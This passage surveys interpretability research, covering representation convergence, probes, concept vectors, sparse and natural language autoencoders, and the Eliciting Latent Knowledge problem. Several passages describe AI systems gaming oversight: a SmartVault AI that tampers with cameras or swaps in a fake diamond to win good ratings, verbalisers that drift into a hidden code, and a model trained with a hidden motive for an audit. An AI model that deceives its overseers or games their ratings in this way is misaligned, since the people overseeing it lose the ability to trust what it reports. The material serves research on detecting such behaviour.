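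Wentworth and Lorell tried the idea on a dataset of about 150 irises, with four measurements for each flower. They ran one clustering program twice from different starting points and measured how well the groups from one run predicted the groups from the other. Knowing one run's groups reduced the uncertainty about the other's from 1.57 bits to about 0.22. This is below the theory's limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits, but those limits ignore a slight difference in which flowers the two runs predicted, and Wentworth and Lorell do not yet know how to account for it. The result illustrates the idea, but both runs used the same program and the same measurements, so it does not test whether different kinds of learner would form similar groups.

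### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present evidence from a wider range of systems in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks with different designs, training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. In their analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

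Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many alternatives. Huh and colleagues restrict the claim to systems that must do many things well. They grant that a narrow system may do better with shortcuts, and the vest detector is a narrow system.

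They also prove convergence for an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur close together in time from things that do not. Up to a constant, such a network learns to make the similarity of *a* and *b* equal to

log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)]

which measures how much more likely *a* becomes when *b* is nearby. If photographs and sentences each recorded the same events one for one, these probabilities would be identical in both, and an image network and a language network would arrive at the same similarities. Real records are not one for one. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

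One way to measure convergence in real networks is to compare nearest neighbours. For each item in a set, each network has a list of the *k* other items it places closest to that item. The score is the fraction of items that appear on both networks' lists, averaged over the whole set. An image network can be compared with a language network by using captioned pictures, where one network is given the picture and the other is given the caption.

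Among 78 vision models, those that succeeded at more visual tasks agreed more with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, although none of the language models had trained on images. The agreement score is the average share of ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common across 1,024 captioned pictures. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which is fewer than two neighbours in ten but far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

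### Revised measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. A wide layer describes each item with thousands of numbers, and with only about a thousand items, some of those numbers line up by chance. Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

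Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeats the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This shows how high a score can get by chance. They then find the score *τ* that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescale the real score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or to zero if *s* is below *τ*.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. On a measure that compares similarities across the whole set at once, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on how far away the neighbours were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

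Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language networks agree on which items are similar, because being nearest means little in a small collection. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour in both networks may be the only other car. Among millions, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the image network, but a caption about the same make of car in the language network. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two networks had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two image networks, or two language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in enlarged collections.

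Agreement between image and language networks held steady in larger collections only when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion, staying at 1% of all items. That amounts to agreement on broad categories. The earlier studies compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so they too had measured agreement on broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the upward trend had continued. It had not continued on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than a simple average did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions cannot explain the whole gap.

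They conclude that images and text share a coarse structure but differ in their fine structure. Their results for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, support this less clearly than the results for their enlarged collections do. In ImageNet, agreement between image and language networks was hardly lower within single classes, such as one breed of dog, than between whole classes. As a share of the agreement among vision models, it was 77% to 85% within classes and about 84% between them.

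*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the newest revision, separates two questions that Gröger and colleagues had combined: whether networks agree locally or globally, and whether they agree on which items are related or on the distances between them. To measure global agreement on which items are related, You and colleagues find the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each network, then count the links that two networks share. Agreement on links generally rose with model size, as agreement on neighbours did. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened both locally and globally, and the trend with model size flattened.

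The result depended heavily on how closely a shared link's lengths in the two networks had to match. Each shared link counts for exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂|/*τ*), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its two lengths and *τ* here sets the tolerance. For lengths of 0.5 and 0.6, the link keeps 83% of its weight at *τ* = 1 and practically none at *τ* = 0.01. The shortest set of links also always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. These make up at least half of the links, so part of the "global" agreement is local agreement counted again.

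Losing the distances matters for forecasting because the robot in the earlier example braked for any scene within a certain distance of its stored hazard. Two networks can place the same scene nearest to the hazard but at different distances, so that only one of them brakes.

### Agreement between machines and agreement with people

Two robots that learn from the same warehouse footage would probably both learn to detect vests. Their detections would match almost perfectly, but both robots would drive at a visitor without a vest. Networks can converge because the data they share is biased, or because of the people who build them. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

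*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an objection from the philosophy of mind. If a pattern in the network appears whenever a person or a vest is in view, it might stand for *person*, for *vest*, or for *person or vest*. Correlation-based measures cannot distinguish between these possibilities, however high the score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

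A proper test of whether networks learn human concepts on their own has to include data from people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a test that treats brain activity as another record of reality, alongside images and text. If Huh and colleagues are right, whatever makes networks' representations more similar to each other should also make them more similar to the brain's.

Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from the words that occur together in text and another from the colours that occur together in photographs. Both roughly matched the standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This small result is evidence that machines can recover a human ordering without being taught it. It does not show where a machine would draw the line between blue and green, which people themselves disagree about.

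For language models, *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories that nobody had labelled. It trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, but forced it to reach the answer by choosing among unnamed subgroups. With two early models, BERT and ELMo, the subgroups were stable. Some separated the names of people from other names, much as a person would. Others reflected distinctions absent from the standard labels, such as between large and small numbers. So the models had learned something like the concept *person*, at least for names, from text that people wrote.

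### Concepts that depend on people

Handing over a key involves the same movement whether it is a favour or a betrayal. It becomes a betrayal because of a promise, someone's reliance on that promise, and perhaps a local understanding of what friends owe each other. Two camera views of the handover may not show whether it is a betrayal, so *betrayal* is not a natural latent in those images, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees nothing about it.

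A system could also learn the concept of betrayal from people's reactions, which are part of the world too. A victim's anger and neighbours' gossip are evidence of betrayal, and the concept is useful to a system that has to predict them. This argument works well for language models but doesn't apply to a robot that learns from pictures of aisles. Even a language model would be taking the concept from human practice, and its version would depend on which practice dominated its training text.

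A learning system might also pick up people's mistakes. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, an informal essay, distinguishes what people call a tree from what is actually a tree. To predict human writing, a system needs the test that people apply, including the cases where a convincing fake fools them. The concept that botanists would settle on after long study is much less useful for this. Learning people's test suits an operator who wants to forecast what the system will *call* a tree, but an operator who relies on the system to find real trees would be misled when a fake turned up.

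### Concepts that people lack

According to the same essay, a system's own concepts should move further from ours as it becomes more capable, because it will use facts that nobody has noticed. Chess players have already had to study ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, takes the most extreme position. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth quotes him as calling AI thought "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and interprets him as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters.

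Different goals could lead systems to form different concepts even if neither system is more capable. A robot that mops a warehouse and one that carries crates might have identical cameras and networks. The mopping robot needs to distinguish wet floor from dry, but the other could ignore the difference unless it started to skid. Neither has a practical use for the concept *easy to understand*, which depends on who is trying to understand.

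Yudkowsky's claim goes further than measurements of current networks support. These networks recover the layout of colours, the names of people and the broad categories of photographs, and the case for convergence is good for concepts of these kinds. For fine distinctions the evidence is mixed. For social concepts it comes from systems that learned from human text, so it cannot show that a system would arrive at them unaided. The tests also use pictures that people took and captions that people wrote, and they measure how far networks agree about them. A network could therefore acquire a concept that no person has, and act on it, without any change in its score.

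## Reading a trained network in human terms

Engineers can try to read a trained network's activations in human terms without changing its weights. They can choose a human concept, such as *person*, and search the activations for it, or they can extract a vocabulary from the network and then work out what its entries mean. For language models, newer methods turn activations into words or whole paragraphs. All of these methods can show that a network has information about a concept, but to predict the network's behaviour, an operator also needs to know whether it uses that information.

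### Probes

An engineer who wants to find *person* in the robot's network can train a probe. She labels pictures of the aisles 1 if they show a person and 0 if they don't, runs them through the network, and records one layer's activation *h* for each picture. Then she fits a small classifier to the recorded activations, commonly a logistic regression:

*P*(person | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

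The term *w* · *h* multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting sets the weights *w* and an offset *b* so that pictures with people get high probabilities and the rest get low ones. The network doesn't change. The engineer then tests the probe on pictures she didn't use for fitting.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language model activations to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had run on a front page. They scored each probe by the chance that it gives a random "yes" example a higher probability than a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

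A probe's high score can mislead the engineer. If everyone in her pictures wears a vest, she may have built a second vest detector. She can rule this out by adding pictures of visitors without vests and vests without people. But even a probe that detects people correctly may have found a pattern that has no influence on braking, because the brakes aren't used in fitting the probe. The network could have learned that pattern from general photographs before it learned to brake by detecting vests.

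To test whether the network uses the pattern, she has to change the activation. She can raise the "person" number in an empty aisle, as in the earlier example, by adding some of *w* to the activation, which researchers call steering. She can also subtract the part of the activation that lies along *w*, which is called ablation. If the robot then brakes for people exactly as before, its braking doesn't depend on that direction in that layer. She should repeat each test with a change of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough change can disrupt almost any behavior. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

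### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, a method that combines a probe with a test of influence and works on an image classifier that has already been trained.

1. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
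2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The vector *v*, of length 1, that points at right angles from the classifier's boundary towards the concept's side is the concept activation vector.
3. For each picture of a class, such as zebras, the analyst calculates how fast the network's score for that class, *g*, rises as the activation moves a tiny distance along *v*. This is the directional derivative, *S* = ∇*g*(*h*) · *v*.
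4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures in step 1. A concept that matters to the class should give consistent scores. They keep a concept only if a *t*-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no systematic effect.

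In two widely used image classifiers, the concept *red* mattered for fire engines, *striped* for zebras, and *Siberian husky* for dogsleds. An operator who knew about the huskies might predict that the classifier would be more likely to report a dogsled in a picture of a husky, even with no sled. The concept vectors also reflect what the examples happened to show. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes.

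The directional derivative comes closer than a probe's score to showing that the network uses a concept, because it involves the network's output. But it describes only the effect of a tiny change, and *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a high derivative doesn't measure how large a part the concept played in the decision. TCAV also keeps only the derivative's sign, so a concept that raises the score of every zebra picture by a negligible amount gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's vectors can be inconsistent from layer to layer, mixed up with those of related concepts, and dependent on where in the picture the concept appears.

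The vector that best detects a concept may not point in the direction in which the concept changes a network's activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the usual concept vectors can produce arbitrary TCAV scores, even for a network that ignores the concept.

A layer with just two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number rises by 1 when a person is present and also rises with the brightness of the lamps, while the second records only the brightness. The classifier does best by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels out the lamps, so its vector points along (1, −1). But a person changes the activation only along (1, 0). Now suppose the robot brakes more readily in bright light and nothing else affects its braking. People then have no influence on braking, but the derivative along (1, −1) is negative for every picture. The TCAV score is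 therefore 0, which wrongly implies that people always make the robot less likely to brake. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not expose the error, because the lamps would distort every run in the same way. *Navigating Neural Space* instead fitted vectors to how the activations change with the concept, and in its experiments these vectors measured the concept's influence correctly.

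### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for, and nobody in the warehouse thought of vests. A sparse autoencoder extracts a list of candidate concepts from the network's distributed representation without using labels.

The autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

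*z* = *σ*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ

The encoder turns the activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries researchers call features or latents. The function *σ* sets most of them to zero. The decoder uses the few that remain to produce *ĥ*, an estimate of the original activation. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α**R*(*z*)

The first term is the squared error of the estimate. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest features. For example, the autoencoder in the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) represented each activation of the language model GPT-2 with 64 of 16,384 features.

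The features come without names. To label one, researchers collect texts that strongly activate it and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. They can test the label by checking whether a language model given the label can pick out the texts that activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using 100 activating and 100 other texts per feature. The labels scored 0.72 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5. Such labels describe when a feature is active, but not how it affects the network's output.

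The dictionary doesn't seem to be simply a list of the concepts the network uses, because training a second autoencoder produces many different features. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other dictionary that pointed in nearly the same direction, in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 for the model Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller dictionary for a much smaller model. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in the smaller dictionary appeared in only one. Some of these had excellent labels. For example, the label for a feature that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865.

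The size of the dictionary also changes the list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that the smaller ones were incomplete, because some of the added features carried information they had missed. Many features in the larger dictionaries could in turn be broken down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not basic units either.

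Gerasimov and colleagues found more stability. Across 96 runs, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They used a smaller dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. They also compared only the decoders, a looser test. Most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable group responded mostly to the surface of the text, such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

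Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features mattered by removing some and passing the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Different runs seem to divide that region along different axes.

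An auditor who does not find a feature in one dictionary has poor evidence that the network lacks the concept, because another run or a larger dictionary might have contained it. A convincing label is not conclusive evidence that the network has the concept, either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders produced features with plausible labels from a network that had random weights and had therefore learned nothing.

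Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's features are useful for finding known concepts. For each of their 113 questions, they picked the features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on those instead of on the raw activation. They then tested whether adding this option would help a researcher who already had ordinary probes. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen the autoencoder's features for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average result would have been slightly worse than with ordinary probes alone. The added option gave no average gain when examples were few or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong. On new kinds of text, the feature-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

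That comparison gives both methods a concept that people had already named, but the main appeal of an autoencoder is that it might suggest a concept they had not thought of, such as *vest*. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at some uses of this kind. The autoencoder's features helped reveal faulty labels and accidental patterns in datasets, but simple methods without an autoencoder worked about as well. The researchers don't rule out that the features are more useful for other tasks.

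### Natural language autoencoders

A feature's label is a phrase that somebody attaches afterwards. In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a method that turns an activation directly into four or five short English passages. They build it from two modified copies of the model whose activations they want to read (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

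The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it. The activation *h* goes in where the placeholder's own vector would be, and the verbaliser produces a text *z*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It receives the text without the activation and outputs an estimate of the activation, *R*(*z*). Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error over many activations and explanations:

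*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

This is the same kind of error that a sparse autoencoder minimises, except that the information has to pass through a text of a few hundred words.

To make the error *L* easier to judge, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and if *L*₀ were 0.5 and *L* were 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

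Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions already explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

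The rest of training needs no summaries. Each step takes a batch of activations and lets the verbaliser produce texts for them. The reconstructor then takes one step of ordinary regression, which shifts its weights to reduce the squared error on those texts. The verbaliser can't learn in the same way, because its weights affect the error only through the words it happens to choose. It learns by reinforcement instead. Each text earns the reward

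*r*(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

so a smaller error means a higher reward. In the versions for openly available models, the program compares several texts for the same activation and makes the better ones more likely in future. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from the language it started with. At the end, the explanations account for 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

The reward does not depend on whether a text is true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved, so the two copies had in effect developed a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished versions for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning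 of the words.

### A planned rhyme and replies in Russian

In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it" by ending the second line with "starving rabbit". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and computed the difference, Δ, between the two resulting activations. They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's own activation at the end of the first line and let the model continue. With a large enough multiple, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some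 of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat, and the method worked only about half the time.

The activation at that point does influence the rhyme, but the test doesn't firmly establish how. Adding a vector made from a text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, turned the difference into a vector as before, and added it. Odd answers became much more common, and increased more than they did with a random vector, although the edit hadn't changed the words "odd" and "even".

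In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. When one replied in Russian, the explanations showed that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The user's mention of vodka does not seem to have been the cue, because the explanations referred to Russian even before the vodka came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

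The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the language of the reply was mentioned well before the reply began, while other foreign languages were hardly mentioned. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated foreign questions in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints. They searched the training data and found such pairs. This supports their hypothesis, although only retraining the model without the pairs would show that the pairs had caused the replies.

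Both cases began with an explanation and ended with a different kind of evidence, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the method this way, as a source of hypotheses. They also tested its value in an audit, in which AI agents tried to identify a hidden motive that the researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%. The auditors were AI agents, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations would help a person.

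### False claims in the explanations

Some of the explanations made false claims. For the couplet, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

Most false claims were still related to the subject, as the chronicle was. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted claims by how specific they were, those about the theme of a text were true more often than those about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. This makes sense if the theme really is in the activations, because it would then stay there from one word to the next and keep shaping the explanations, whereas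 a detail the verbaliser invents to fill out a sentence will often be different the next time. A repeated claim can still be false, since neighbouring activations resemble each other and could prompt the same mistake twice.

They also deleted claims one at a time and ran the shortened explanations through the reconstructor. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims. All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text, but operators would most like to rely on claims about what the model believes or intends, which can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could draw a conclusion from the activation that the original model never drew, and the explanation would then present that conclusion as the original model's.

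Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction accuracy as the training criterion. Accurate reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still describe the activation wrongly.

There is some quantitative support for natural language autoencoders. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Part of the problem is that the reconstructor, which rebuilds activations from explanations, trains alongside the verbaliser that writes them, so it can learn to use patterns in the verbaliser's text even when the text is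 false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore distinguishes between an explanation's score with this reconstructor and its score with an independent one.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the task between two models. One reconstructs the original text from the activation, and the other, which gets no training in the process, answers questions about the reconstructed text. A person can inspect the text before the second model uses it. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 more of the details than the best earlier one. Even a more accurate reconstruction of the text a model has read does not show what the model will do.

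### Representations that a model can put into words

*Spider* can be present in a language model's activations without the model being able to say so or reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model can put into words, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A small change to an activation *h*ₜ, at position *t* in a text, alters the final layer at that position and at later ones, and so changes which words the model is likely to produce. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these effects and average them over positions and 1,000 prompts:

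*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*ₜ, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

If we multiply an activation by *J* and then apply the model's usual step for choosing the next word, we get a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. *J* is averaged over prompts to remove effects specific to any one prompt.

In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" was in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it appeared near the top of the list in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's *spider* component for *ant* and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping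 the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from some "8" included in the *spider* component.

These word-like components never account for more than 10% of the variance in the network's activations. To test how much the model depended on them, Gurnee and colleagues built probe directions, without using the lens, for the unspoken steps in 90 questions. They split each direction into a part that the lens could express in words, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the expressible part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they also held the expressible part fixed so that later layers couldn't rebuild it. Most of what the probes picked up therefore had little effect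 on the model's answers.

The lens covers only concepts for which the model has a single word or word fragment, so it would have no entry for "person without a vest". Some researchers get around this by coining new words for a machine's concepts. Swapping small numbers also often failed, perhaps because the model doesn't represent them in a form the lens can detect.

Even where the lens works, a concept can be easy to read and have no effect on a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in Spanish and other languages. When the passage was in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was readable in every task. When they replaced *Spanish* with *French* in the activations, the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent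 Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The model must have used some other representation of the language for these last two tasks. Somebody who knew only that "Spanish" was readable could have wrongly predicted that replacing it would change the continuation.

A model can also use information that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model text with lines of equal width and had it write more. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in its activations changed that answer to 65, and changed F to S when the question asked only for the first letter of the count, but it did not move the line breaks.

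## Why a match on known cases can fail on new ones

Suppose the engineer checks the warehouse robot on 100 labelled scenes. In 50, a person in a vest is standing in the aisle, and in the other 50 the aisle is empty. The robot stops for every person and never in an empty aisle. Both "it stops for people" and "it stops for vests" fit all 100 scenes.

The company then moves the robot to a hospital, where nobody wears a vest. The engineer tests 100 more scenes, 50 with a person in the corridor and 50 without, and the robot never stops. "It stops for vests" is correct for all 100 scenes, while "It stops for people" is correct only for the 50 empty corridors, which is no better than chance.

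More footage from the warehouse would not have helped. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a record of the robot's behaviour on the odds between the two readings:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *P*(record | people) / *P*(record | vests)

Both readings, "people" and "vests", predict the whole warehouse record with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the record covers 100 scenes or a million. An engineer who started out thinking "people" was nine times as likely as "vests" still thinks so after seeing the record, and her confidence comes entirely from that starting assumption.

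Two more rules fit the same 100 scenes. Of the four possible combinations of person and vest, the warehouse footage covers only scenes with both and scenes with neither. The robot might stop for people, for vests, for either, or only for the two together. The hospital scenes rule out "people" and "either", because the robot didn't stop there for people without vests. To decide between the remaining two rules, the engineer has to hang a vest on a hook and see whether the robot stops. Labelled cases can eliminate a rule only if it disagrees with at least one of them, so more rules remain possible for every feature that the cases don't vary independently.

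### When nobody can label the decisive case

The engineer can tell the right label for the visitor in the grey jacket, because anyone can see that the visitor is a person. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a harder situation, in which people can't tell what the right label is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

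"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the SmartVault, a building that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate such videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program picks the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating. Some actions get a good rating because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, even though the video doesn't show it.

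To extract that information, engineers attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones. At least two very different reporters would give the right answers on the training scenes.

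- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The labels come from people who watched the videos, so the human simulator reproduces the process that generated them. Where people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either. If a convincing fake fools a labeller even once, the simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the translator.

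Asking the question more carefully doesn't help. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* compares the reporter to a person in a room with a computer that simulates a scene molecule by molecule. That person may fully understand that we want to know what is actually there, but still has to find it among the simulated molecules.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible system for which that method would produce something like a human simulator. In most of their examples, both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows that show which depend on which.

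*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first proposes ways to get better labels. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then report what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the scene wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses gets it right. That second reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

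AI assistants could teach people the physics that the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest, but object that this teaching might take too much computation. The predictor learned through small adjustments to its weights, and reaching the same knowledge through experiments and explanations that people can follow might take far more computation. They want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training. In another approach, known as imitative generalisation, a program searches for the change to a person's model of the world that lets the person predict the videos best. In the worst case, the best model doesn't include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", and somebody who adopted it could no longer answer the question.

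Training could also penalise complexity, which should favour the translator over the human simulator, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only definitions of the concepts in question. This works while the predictor is small. A predictor that represents the world as atoms might need a very long definition of "diamond", with no obvious limit on its length, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the person. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the definition may stay short, because the predictor will itself use a concept similar to "diamond".

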